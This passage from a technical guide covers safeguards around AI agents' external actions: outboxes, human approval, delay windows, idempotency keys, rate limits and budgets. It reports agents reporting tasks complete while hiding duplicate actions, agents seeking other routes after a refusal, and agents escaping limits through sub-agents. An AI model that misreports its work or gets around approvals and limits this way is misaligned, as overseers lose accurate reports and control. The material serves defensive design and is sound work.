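The last test combined faults, conflicting agents and irreversible messages. With a 10% fault rate, 84% of Atomix's runs were clean. Version checks, whole-task locks and try-confirm-cancel scored between 79% and 82%, too close to distinguish statistically. Compensation alone scored 68%, and no protection scored 67%.

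Mohammadi and colleagues also deliberately made compensations fail. At each failure rate, Atomix correctly identified whether the task had left something behind in all 600 trials. With this feature turned off, it wrongly reported 36 of 600 tasks as clean. An operator can act on an accurate report of a failed cancellation, for example by phoning the hotel.

### Checking the whole task with Cordon

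Some harmful tasks consist entirely of acceptable steps. In an example from Chen and colleagues, who built the transaction system Cordon, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Reading the log is necessary and writing to the team is normal, but together the steps may publish the key. A filter that searches the message for the exact key could miss it if the summary has changed the key's form.

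Cordon records which earlier results each new result came from, so it can trace the message back to the log. It makes file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and holds external actions in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the sources, the file changes, the waiting messages and the agent's permissions together. It then commits the files and releases the messages, or discards them all.

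Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, built by pairing each of nine types of existing defence with each of five types of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the harmful action took effect in all 45. Simplified versions of the existing defences, most of which look at one prompt, call or output at a time, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other five only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45 before the harmful action took effect.

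The result is strong, but the test favours Cordon. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around harm that emerges across several steps, and the rules that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation. They ran each workflow with one type of defence, so the comparison does not show how well several would work together. *Cordon* shows that checks on single calls can miss this kind of harm, but the 100% rate should not be expected for risks that no rule covers.

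Cordon's extra checks did not noticeably reduce the agent's ability to do harmless work. On two standard benchmarks, the agent scored 90% and 100% with Cordon, and 87.5% and 100% without it. Like Atomix, Cordon protects only the calls that pass through it. It either rejects tools whose effects it can't describe or records that those effects have crossed its boundary.

Independent evidence on these systems is limited. Trofimov and Novikov, who built neither Atomix nor Cordon, compared the stated coverage of both with a list of eight ways external effects go wrong, but did not run either system. They concluded that both handle effects left behind by a failed task, provided the compensations work, but only partly protect against duplicates. *UndoBench* (2026) could serve as a common test. It uses 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios to measure recovery separately from an agent's skill at the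 task.

### Releasing held actions with human approval

Software can check that a refund matches the order, but it may not be able to determine whether the customer's complaint is genuine. In such cases, the harness can keep the action in the outbox until a person approves it. This works only if the person examines the request before approving it.

There is good reason to doubt that people will keep reviewing actions carefully. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than trust in the agent. An operator that gives the agent more freedom because of that record could be relying on reviews that nobody carried out.

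*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. These are reports of problems, so they do not show how often approval works.

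The obvious remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting its coding agent act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, reduced prompts by 84%. Sandboxing suits file edits, but a refund has to take effect outside the sandbox. Some products instead ask the user to approve a plan once. The user then sees the purpose of the steps, but the agent's actual calls may differ from the plan.

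A second language model can also decide whether to release an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that this is often the only alternative to user approval in commercial agents, and that users may have little control over the model's decisions. A model does not get tired, but it can make mistakes, so it is better suited to sorting requests for a person to review than to approving irreversible actions alone.

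With an outbox, the harness can send fewer and better approval requests. If the refund agent requested approval before every refund and every email, a supervisor would get 60 requests an hour and, at 20 seconds each, spend 20 minutes of every hour on them. The harness could combine each refund and its email into one request, which halves the number, and request approval only for refunds above $100. If one refund in 15 is that large, the supervisor gets two requests an hour and can spend several minutes on each.

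The approval request should describe the effect of the action rather than the command. For a large refund, the supervisor needs the amount, the price of the order, any earlier refunds, the customer's complaint and the text of the email. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests stating whether the action is recoverable. The shop can test its reviewers by occasionally adding a fake refund request that the sender will never pay. If a supervisor approves eight of 20 obviously bad refunds, review is catching only about 60% of such refunds.

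Approval must also apply to exactly what the person saw. Cordon ties each approval to one action, one destination and a period of time. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a $40 refund and then change the row to $400, or use an old approval for a new payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents often look for another route after a refusal, so a rejection should also cancel the task's other held actions.

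### Delay windows

A delay window holds an action for a set time, then releases it unless someone has cancelled it. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before erasing a volume. If nobody responds, an action that needs approval stays in the outbox, whereas a delayed action goes ahead. Delays therefore create less work than approvals but protect only against mistakes that someone notices in time.

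The window has to be longer than the interval between checks. For example, suppose a fault makes the refund agent issue a $40 refund every ten seconds, and a supervisor checks after an hour. With a 15-minute window, the refunds from the first 45 minutes have gone out, so the shop loses $10,800 and saves $3,600. With a 70-minute window, all 360 refunds are still in the outbox, and the supervisor can cancel them without asking any customer to return money.

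Most customers would hardly notice an extra 70 minutes, since card refunds usually take days to arrive. A login code that came 70 minutes late would be useless, so the shop has to set the window separately for each kind of action. It could delay refunds of up to $100 and require approval for larger ones. In both cases, the sender should repeat its checks just before releasing a refund, and the agent's credential must not let it approve a row or shorten its delay.

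## Retrying when the agent cannot tell whether an action happened

Once a refund leaves the outbox, the shop relies on the payment provider's reply to learn whether the money went out. Suppose a customer paid $100 for two items and is due $40 back for one of them. The harness sends the refund request, waits 30 seconds and receives no reply. Such a timeout has three possible causes:

- The request never reached the provider, so nobody has paid anything.
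- The provider paid the refund, but its reply got lost.
- The request is still on its way, perhaps in a queue, and the provider will pay the refund in a minute or an hour.

A timeout carries no information from the provider, so it looks the same in all three cases. Looking up the customer's refunds may not show which one occurred. An empty list fits the first and third cases, and also the second if the provider updates the list with a delay. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls such cases observation-equivalent, meaning that the response is equally likely in each case, and all look-ups return the same result until the action becomes visible.

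An error message can be just as ambiguous. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, advises developers who receive a 500 error (a general server error) to treat the request's outcome as unknown, because the operation may still have taken effect.

### The choices after a timeout

The table shows how many $40 refunds the customer ends up with under each choice.

| Choice | Request never arrived | Refund paid, reply lost | Request still on its way |
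|---|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | One | Two | Two |
| Look for the refund, then send again if it is missing | One | One if the list is current, otherwise two | Two if the look-up comes too early |
| Wait, then look, then send again if it is missing | One, but late | One if the wait covers the list's delay | One if the wait is long enough, otherwise two |
| Send again with the same idempotency key | One | One | One |
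| Do nothing more | None | One | One |
| Hand over to a person | Depends on what the person can find out | Depends on what the person can find out | Depends on what the person can find out |

A person helps only if they can get information the harness doesn't have. A supervisor at the shop sees the same list of refunds, but can phone the provider and ask whether the request is still queued.

If the service doesn't support idempotency keys and the harness can't find out whether the action happened, the operator has to decide whether repeating it would be worse than leaving it undone. A duplicate confirmation email is a small nuisance, so the harness can reasonably resend it. A duplicate payment to a supplier may be hard to recover, so the harness should wait for a person to investigate before retrying.

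Some actions are harmless to repeat. In Li's simulated billing service, a second request to refund a charge in full returns an error because the charge has already been refunded. The service does not reject a second $40 refund on a $100 order, because it looks like a legitimate refund for another item. An operator can sometimes avoid this problem by giving the agent a tool that sets a value, such as "mark this order as cancelled", instead of one that adds something each time it is used.

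### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller sends with a request so that the service carries it out at most once. The service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without repeating the action.

The harness should create the key when it adds the refund to the outbox, and save it there before the first attempt. If the sender crashes and restarts, it can then use the same key. The procedure below follows Stripe's rules for the older version of its interface:

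```text
Send the refund with the key saved in the outbox row.

Success               -> mark the row as done
Timeout               -> pause, then send again with the same key
Error 409 (same key   -> wait, then send again with the same key
  still in progress)
Error 500             -> look up the refund; do not create a new key
No answer in 24 hours -> stop sending, look up the refund,
                         and hand over to a person if it is unclear
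```

The pauses should grow with each attempt, since rapid retries add load to a service that may already be struggling.

The 24-hour limit exists because Stripe may delete a key after that time, and it treats a request with a deleted key as new. The newer version of Stripe's interface has a 30-day window, while the billing company Chargebee has a 30-minute window, according to its *Idempotent requests*. An agent that resumes a task after waiting an hour for approval could therefore safely retry a request with Stripe but not with Chargebee.

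Keys also lack a finished standard. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one through the body that sets internet standards, but it was still a draft in October 2026. It requires services to publish their rules on keys, including any expiry, and forbids callers to reuse a key for a different request. It also warns that callers cannot assume a server will act on a key. A service that ignores keys may still accept the request without returning an error, so the operator has to read the documentation and test the service.

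The key can be a random identifier, provided the harness saves it. In its tests, *UndoBench* instead calculates the key from the task, the tool and its arguments. This method reproduces the same key after a crash, but it assumes that two identical calls in one task are the same action. If a customer is due $40 for each of two items, the provider would treat the second refund as a repeat and not pay it. Stripe advises against using personal data, such as an email address, as a key.

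An idempotency key only prevents duplicates of a single request. If two refund agents handle the same complaint and each creates a key, the provider pays twice. The customer is also compensated twice if a refund times out but goes through, and the agent assumes it failed and offers store credit instead. The harness should therefore report the outcome of a timed-out refund to the model as unknown, and block every other form of refund on that order until the outcome is known.

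Repeated calls are also becoming part of normal operation. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a revision in which a tool that needs an answer from the user returns a question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. A server that issued a refund before asking could issue another when the client repeats the call, so it should do nothing permanent until it has every answer it needs.

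### Why checking cannot be enough

Li proves two propositions about these choices. Both concern exactly-once execution, which means that every required action takes effect once and no more.

The first covers a request that has no key and adds a new effect each time it runs. The request times out at *t*₀, then either never runs or runs later, at *t*₀ + *δ*. Look-ups show an effect only after a lag *λ*. The policy can be any that acts only on what it observes.

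**Proposition 1.** If the policy always completes the task within time *T* in the world where the request never runs, then it produces a duplicate in the other world whenever *δ* > *T* + *λ*.

The proof compares the two worlds. In the world where the request never runs, the policy must send it again by *t*₀ + *T* to complete the task. Until it does, every look-up returns the same result in the other world, because the delayed request has not yet run, so the policy sends the request again there too. The original request then also runs, and the action happens twice.

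For example, suppose a harness always resends a missing refund within ten minutes, and the provider's list of refunds runs two minutes behind. If the original goes through 15 minutes after the timeout, the customer receives both refunds, $80 in total. A more capable model would not help, because the original refund does not appear in the list until after the harness has resent it. The policy can avoid the duplicate only by sometimes leaving the refund unpaid.

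The one exception is when the provider guarantees that no request stays in flight longer than *Δ*. The harness can then wait until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ*, look once and decide safely. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

**Proposition 2.** Suppose a service executes the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If the agent resends a request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement, the service executes the request exactly once.

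The harness keeps sending the request until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one copy takes effect. Every copy, including the delayed original, carries the same key, so the action isn't repeated.

Real services meet these conditions only in part. If a provider deletes its keys after 30 minutes, a repeated request that arrives later can run again. When a request to the older version of Stripe's interface ends in error 500, Stripe stores that error and returns it for every repeat. Resending is then safe but may never produce an acknowledgement, so the shop has to look up the refund or rely on webhooks, which are messages that Stripe sends to the shop's server when something changes. Stripe recommends attaching the shop's own identifier to each object so that the shop can match these messages to its records.

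### What agents did in LIMBO

To see how agents behave in practice, Li built LIMBO, which simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents had jobs such as charging three customers and notifying the finance team. In most runs, LIMBO injected one fault into a chosen write (a call that changes something). A ledger recorded every action that took effect, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

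The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models in September 2026. Some ran in a minimal harness and some in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate in the minimal harness. The six frontier models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the two weaker ones are GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. (Li reports the ninth, GPT-4.1, separately because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.)

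| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the server returned an error | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% each |

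Frontier models did well in the first row because they usually checked whether the write had happened before retrying. When the write was still in progress, this check wrongly suggested that it had failed. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a post on a simulated LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find its own, and published again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt, after the agent had reported the task complete.

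Agents that waited before resending a late write did no better. All 123 that paused for at least a minute produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a service whose look-ups lag, and they waited for the documented lag, starting from the timeout. But the lag starts when the write takes effect, and the agents could not know when that was. Agents that never sent the write again avoided a duplicate in 99% of 84 runs.

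Double delivery is even harder to handle, because the agent receives an ordinary success response and has no reason to check for a duplicate. Only an idempotency key sent with the first attempt can prevent it.

Frontier agents duplicated more writes when a service had a misleading look-up than when it had none. Without a look-up, they asked the simulated operator for help in 87% of the runs where the write had taken effect or would do so, and duplicated 13% of the writes. With a misleading look-up, they duplicated 28% to 31%. This comparison overstates the benefit of asking for help, because LIMBO's operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 simulated minutes.

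Every task ended with an instruction that each action should happen exactly once. In a test with six models, removing that instruction raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that a look-up can resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late writes. Most operators' prompts probably don't include such an instruction, so their agents may do worse than the table suggests.

### What keys changed and what they left

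In LIMBO's standard set-up, only two of the 11 kinds of write that needed an idempotency key accepted one. Li then let all 11 accept one, described the option in each tool's documentation and changed nothing else. Across four models, the share of faulty runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of runs without being told to.

The remaining duplicates came from how the agents handled the keys. None of the 432 late writes that agents resent with the original key produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, so the service could not match the retry to it, and 68% of these cases ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key for the retry, for instance by appending "-retry1", and both produced duplicates. Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

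Most other remedies helped less. Many client libraries resend failed requests automatically, without showing the model the error. When Li added this behaviour for all writes, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The operator should turn off automatic retries for any write that has no key.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a more careful approach, a wrapper around the tools that looks for the earlier action before it lets the agent repeat it. Li tested an extended version, which raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for the weakest of the four models but hardly changed the result for Claude Opus 5.5, which was already checking. When writes landed late, it increased GPT-6 Sol's duplicates from 50% to 71%. After being told that the software would check before any repeat, the model asked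 the operator for help less often, but neither the model nor the software could see requests still in flight.

Even hypothetical software that could see every request in flight reached only 87%, because it could not stop the network from delivering a write twice. The choice of harness made little difference. The three production harnesses and the minimal one all produced duplicates in 26% to 30% of runs.

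The agents' reports would not have revealed the duplicates. Of 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. The shop should find duplicates by comparing its outbox with the provider's records, not by reading the agent's summary.

### What waiting costs

Li also measured how long a harness would have to wait if it did not use keys. When late writes always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before the look-up was enough for 99% exactly-once success, but it lengthened the average run from 2.9 to 3.8 simulated minutes. Waiting is therefore a good choice when the delay has a short, known limit.

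In a second test, the delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale:

| Policy | Runs with every action done exactly once | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| No special policy | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then look | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then look | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
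| Keys on every write, with the harness adding missing ones | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

The hour-long wait applies only to writes with an unknown outcome, and the outbox lets the agent do other work in the meantime. A stronger objection than the length of the wait is that 16% of these runs still ended in a duplicate after it.

A key's lifetime also matters, because some services keep a key for 30 minutes and about 27% of the delays on this scale are longer than that. However, Li chose the distribution, and a real provider's delays may be much shorter.

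Every rate in the study comes from simulated services, where the experimenter decided which writes would fail and how. The 56% figure is therefore the chance of a duplicate when a write is already late, not the chance of a duplicate across all writes.

To estimate its own risk, a shop needs to know how often its requests time out while still on their way. The refund agent issues 240 refunds in an eight-hour day, or 1,680 in a seven-day week. If one request in 1,000 timed out this way, and the agent duplicated 56% of those, the shop would pay about one extra refund a week, or $40. An agent that made the same number of $5,000 supplier payments, with the same timeout and duplication rates, would send out about $5,000 extra a week.

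### Recovery as a separate skill

*UndoBench* (October 2026) measures recovery separately from skill at the task by running each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. Its main study covers 2,880 such pairs. In the runs with a fault, the service carries out the action but its reply is lost. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the pairs whose normal run they had completed. When the harness simply resent failed calls up to three times, 53.3% of the trials ended with a duplicate.

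The main study used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are small and old. Newer models did no better under the same retry rule:

| Model | Normal success, all methods | Recovery with simple retries | Trials with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 51.3% |

These figures seem to conflict with the 0.5% that frontier models achieved in LIMBO for the same fault. The difference is probably due to who decides whether to retry. In LIMBO's standard set-up, the model saw the timeout and could check whether the action had happened before trying again. Here the harness resent the call itself, so even a good model could not have prevented the duplicate.

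Keys again made the largest difference, but only where the service supported them. In the main study, three of the 12 test tasks used a service that did, and adding keys raised recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain. When every service supported keys, the two newer models recovered in 97.2% of the cases they could normally complete, and no trial had a duplicate. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model gave an empty or invalid reply before calling any tool.

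Recovery also depended on when the fault struck. With the newer models, simple retries recovered 78.4% of runs when the fault came before the service had changed anything, since there was nothing to duplicate. But on four tasks where the fault struck halfway through a change, neither retries nor keys recovered any runs. In one of them, an interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked every later attempt. Looking first recovered 25.9%, all from one task in which the agent could see that a new service was already running and only had to direct traffic to it. These results support the condition in Li's second proposition that an interrupted batch must resume where it stopped, which a key on each call does not ensure by itself.

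### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

If an agent recklessly resends a refund request without a key and the first request never arrived, the retry does no harm, and a test that counts only duplicates would treat it as a success. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore tests whether the agent had good grounds to retry. It accepts two: a guarantee from the service that a repeat with the same key has no further effect, or reliable evidence that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. A look-up that returns "not found" is not enough, because the list may be out of date or the request may still be on its way.

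The tests cover four software tasks, such as creating an issue or publishing a release. In one experiment, the prompt explained the service's rules and gave the original key, and some versions added a second key that was not valid for the request. Without the second key, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original in all 40 decisions. When the second key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the same key was labeled "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly 39 times. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, were right every time under all the labels.

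The researchers chose the wording, so the experiment does not show how often stray keys mislead agents in practice. But a log or an earlier message could easily contain a stray key, which is another reason to let the harness manage keys and keep them out of the model's text.

A good decision in a single-step test is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a longer task. In a supporting experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry in all 128 decisions, yet a model of the same name duplicated 65% of late writes in LIMBO. The tasks and settings differed, and LIMBO also allowed up to 40 tool calls, which gave the agent many more chances to resend.

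### Software that plans the recovery

After a timeout, other steps in the task may still be safe to carry out. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps a list of every situation consistent with the evidence so far. Each new observation removes some situations from the list. The software blocks any action that would do new harm in even one of the remaining situations, however unlikely that situation is. For the missing refund, it would block a second request without a key but allow the agent to do a look-up, wait or work on another order.

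A planner then searches several steps ahead and recommends the next action. In 58 pairs of runs with two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, agents that received the recommendation reached 30 certified completions, while agents that saw only the evidence reached nine. A completion counted as certified if the evidence showed that the goal was met and that no request still in flight could spoil it. The models still needed the safeguard, which blocked 317 unsafe proposals without the recommendation and 123 with it.

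Simple rules might help the models as much as the planner did, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this. In a separate test without language models, rules such as "look, then wait, then retry if the key is valid" completed 28 of 37 cases, the same number as the planner. The rules took about 0.14 seconds of computation in total, compared with 9.5 seconds for the planner. An operator could reasonably start with the rules.

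Both versions of the software also received a complete list of the ways the simulated provider could behave, including the possible delays. No shop has such a list, and if a real provider does something that is not on it, the safety check may allow a harmful action. When the evidence is insufficient, the software hands the task to a person. Zhu and colleagues list what that person needs: the requests sent, their known effects, the open possibilities, the remaining work and the actions still permitted.

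### Testing a deployment with lost replies

A shop can't learn from these studies how its own harness and provider behave together, but it can find out by causing the faults deliberately. Many payment providers offer a sandbox, a test version that moves no real money, and Zhu and colleagues recommend using made-up records there. The shop places a proxy between its sender and the sandbox. This small program passes requests and replies along, so it can also drop, delay or repeat them.

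| Fault | What the proxy does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Drops the request | One refund, after a retry |
| Lost reply | Forwards the request and drops the reply | One refund |
| Late request | Reports a timeout and forwards the request ten minutes later | One refund |
| Double delivery | Forwards the request twice | One refund |
| Misleading error | Forwards the request and replaces the reply with error 500 | One refund, and no new key |

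The test then has six steps:

1. Run each task without a fault. If the agent fails here, the problem is the task and not the recovery.
2. Repeat the task with one fault per run, and cover every tool that changes something, including email.
3. Wait until all delayed requests have arrived. A count taken too early will miss exactly the duplicates that the test is meant to find.
4. Count the refunds in the sandbox and the messages in the test mailboxes. Look for missing actions as well as duplicates, since an agent that never retries would otherwise pass.
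5. Compare these counts with the agent's final report, and check in the proxy's log that every attempt at one refund carried the same key.
6. Stop the sender just after it has sent a request, restart it, and confirm that it reuses the saved key. Then set its clock past the key's expiry and confirm that it refuses to resend.

The shop should also test the proxy with simple scripts in place of a model, as Li did for LIMBO. A script that always resends without a key should produce a duplicate after a lost reply, and one that reuses its key should never produce one. If the first script produces no duplicate, either the proxy is faulty or the provider rejects repeats of that action even without a key.

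If *n* independent runs produce no duplicate, the true duplicate rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Thirty runs without a duplicate are compatible with a rate of 10%, and the shop would need about 600 to rule out a rate above 0.5%. Scripts can do most of these runs cheaply if the sender handles retries without the model. If the model decides whether to retry, the shop has to pay for full runs that include the model, and it should repeat them whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the provider.

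## Rate limits and budgets

An idempotency key stops one refund from going out twice, but it doesn't stop an agent from requesting 1,800 separate refunds. The operator needs a rate limit for that, or a budget that caps the total for one task. Both let the operator calculate the largest possible loss in advance.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens an hour. Each refund uses up one token, and when the bucket is empty, the harness refuses the refund. (These tokens are only a count, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes.) The harness stores the number of tokens and the time of the last request, and works out the refill when the next request arrives:

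```text
When the agent requests a refund:
  tokens = min(b, tokens + r × hours since the last request)
  if tokens ≥ 1:  tokens = tokens − 1, then send the refund
  otherwise:      refuse
```

Suppose a fault begins and someone notices it after *T* hours. The bucket held at most *b* tokens at the start and has gained at most *rT* since. It can't go below zero, so

refunds in time *T* ≤ *b* + *rT*.

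If the refund agent has a token bucket that holds 10 refunds and refills at 60 an hour, and 30 minutes pass before anyone notices a fault, at most 10 + 30 = 40 refunds go out, or about $1,600 at $40 each. Without a limit, an agent issuing one refund a second would issue 1,800 in that time, or about $72,000. Noticing the fault after 15 minutes would lower the limited agent's maximum to 25 refunds.

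This limit hardly affects ordinary work. If customers' requests come in independently, at an average of 30 an hour, fewer than one in 10,000 will arrive when the bucket is empty.

Over a longer period, the refill rate matters more than the size of the bucket. In eight hours, the same limit would allow up to 490 refunds. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer networks, describes combining a small bucket that limits bursts with a larger one that limits the long-run average. If the shop added a second bucket that held 100 tokens and gained 35 an hour, the eight-hour maximum would fall to 380.

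Even with two buckets, a fault can do more harm the longer it lasts. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) proposes credentials that permit a fixed number of operations, after which the agent needs a new grant. With a credential for 20 refunds, a runaway agent can issue only 20, however long it runs. The drawback is that a person or a system has to renew the credential regularly, and automatic renewal would turn it back into a rate limit.

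### Why fixed windows let through twice the limit

A simpler design counts refunds and resets the count every hour. With a limit of 60, a faulty agent can pay 60 refunds at 10:59 and another 60 at 11:00, for a total of $4,800 in about two minutes. The token bucket would allow 12 refunds in that time. Scrimba's programming lesson *Fixed window counters* reports the same effect in a test, where 200 requests got through around the reset despite a limit of 100.

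The shop could instead store the time of every refund and count those in the past hour. This is exact, and 60 timestamps take up almost no space. Storing every timestamp takes a lot of space for a service with millions of users, so the internet company Cloudflare estimates the count from the totals for the previous and current periods. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, gives the example of a limit of 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three-quarters of the previous minute still falls within the past 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit.

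In an analysis of 400 million requests, this method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of them. However, it assumes that the earlier requests were evenly spread, which may not be true of a faulty agent. With an hourly limit of 60, an agent that paid 60 refunds at 10:59 could not pay another 60 at once at 11:00, but it could pay about one a minute from then on, making almost 120 payments within an hour.

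### What to count

A limit of 60 refunds an hour would allow a single refund of $50,000. The shop therefore needs a separate limit on value, which it can enforce with a bucket that uses one token per dollar. If that bucket holds at most $400 and refills at $2,400 an hour, it also limits the loss in half an hour to $1,600, regardless of the size of each refund. The bucket blocks every refund above $400, including legitimate ones, so the harness has to send those to a person.

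| What the limit counts | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 60 refunds an hour | One very large refund |
| Money | $2,400 an hour | Thousands of one-cent refunds, each with an email |
| Records changed | 100 orders an hour | A serious error in one order |
| Recipients | 60 email addresses an hour | A secret sent to one outsider |

As with deleted files, the limit has to count the people or rows each call affects, since a single email can go to 5,000 people. The harness can read the number of recipients from the call's arguments, but for a database command it has to use the row-count check before commit.

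### Whose actions to count together

If a shop has 20 refund agents and each has its own bucket of 10 that refills at 60 an hour, together they can pay 800 refunds, worth $32,000, in half an hour. A fault in a shared prompt or a new model could affect all 20 agents at once. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a similar weakness in its own design. The protocol blocks an agent after three denied requests, so an attacker who controls 1,000 agent identities could carry out up to 3,000 high-risk actions before every identity is blocked.

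A limit on the whole fleet closes this gap, but one runaway agent could then use up the shared allowance and leave the other 19 unable to work. The shop should therefore apply both limits and issue a refund only if it fits within each. A third limit, on each customer, helps against someone who has found a way to talk the agent into refunds. Without it, that person could get a fresh task budget for each attempt by opening a new conversation.

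An agent could escape its limit by delegating work to agents it creates. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used and can only add to it. *Agent libOS* (2026) achieves something similar by counting each action against the limits of the agent that took it and every agent above it in the chain.

### Whether to slow, refuse or ask

When an action exceeds a limit, the harness can delay it, refuse it or ask a person. Delay suits an agent that is busy but working correctly, since customers still get their refunds. It is less suitable when the agent is faulty. If the refund agent requests 1,800 refunds in half an hour and the sender pays 40, the other 1,760 stay in the outbox. If an operator then halts the agent but forgets the sender, the sender will keep paying bad refunds for another 29 hours.

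Refusing a request avoids that queue, but the model still has to respond to the error. If it can't issue a refund, it may offer store credit instead, so all forms of compensation should count against the same budget. The error message should also include the time when the agent may try again, or the model may keep repeating the request.

Asking a person makes sense for rare cases, such as the $500 refund. If the harness sent all 1,760 excess requests to a supervisor, the few that deserved attention would be hard to find. One alert about the whole group would be more useful.

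Current guidance favours gradual responses to rising costs. The AWS guidance page *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends slowing an agent as it approaches a daily limit and cutting off individual runaway sessions. Microsoft's TokenOps, which limits what an agent spends on model calls, also responds in stages. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from the information it already has, and it stops the run only at the cap.

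### Checking before the call

A spending limit has to be applied before each action, because a check afterwards cannot prevent the spending. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent spending cap. Three common agent frameworks that count steps and two tools that check spending after each call all exceeded the cap in every one of their 30 runs. Khan's own program never exceeded it. The program estimates the highest possible cost of the next call and refuses the call if that cost would exceed the remaining budget.

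The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they show how each method works but are weak evidence of how often overspending happens in practice. In 160 more varied runs, Khan's program again never exceeded the cap. A four-line counter that made the same estimate did just as well with a single agent, so the advantage came from the timing of the check.

When several agents share an allowance, the check and the deduction also have to be one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two agents could both see the last $40 and both spend it. Khan reproduced this with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units and made calls that used 23 units each. Without a lock, all three calls passed the check and used 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock around the check and the deduction, no trial exceeded the budget.

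The harness should therefore reserve the $40 before it calls the payment provider. If the provider confirms that it paid nothing, the harness returns the money to the allowance. If the request times out, the harness should keep the $40 reserved until the outcome is known. *Agent libOS* follows this rule and charges the maximum when it has no better measurement.

These limits work only if every agent uses the same counter. Microsoft found a bug in TokenOps in which two agents working on one task each kept their own count. Each checked its spending against the full $2 budget, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. Microsoft moved the count into a shared ledger, but by default each agent still reads a local copy and updates the ledger after the call. This is faster than a strict check, which needs a network request before every call, but the local copy can be out of date.

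The possible excess is roughly the number of agents, times the rate at which each one acts, times the delay in updating their copies of the counter. If 20 runaway agents each pay one $40 refund a second and their copies are five seconds old, they can pay about 100 refunds beyond the cap, or $4,000. Cloudflare also updates its counters with a delay, which is reasonable when the harm is a few extra page requests. For payments, a strict check is worth the few milliseconds it usually takes.

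### Budgets for steps and spending

An agent can also waste money without calling any tool that moves it, because the operator pays for every token of text the model processes. The harness resends the whole conversation at each step, so a long task costs far more than its number of steps suggests. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over *N* steps as

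*NP* + *T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2,

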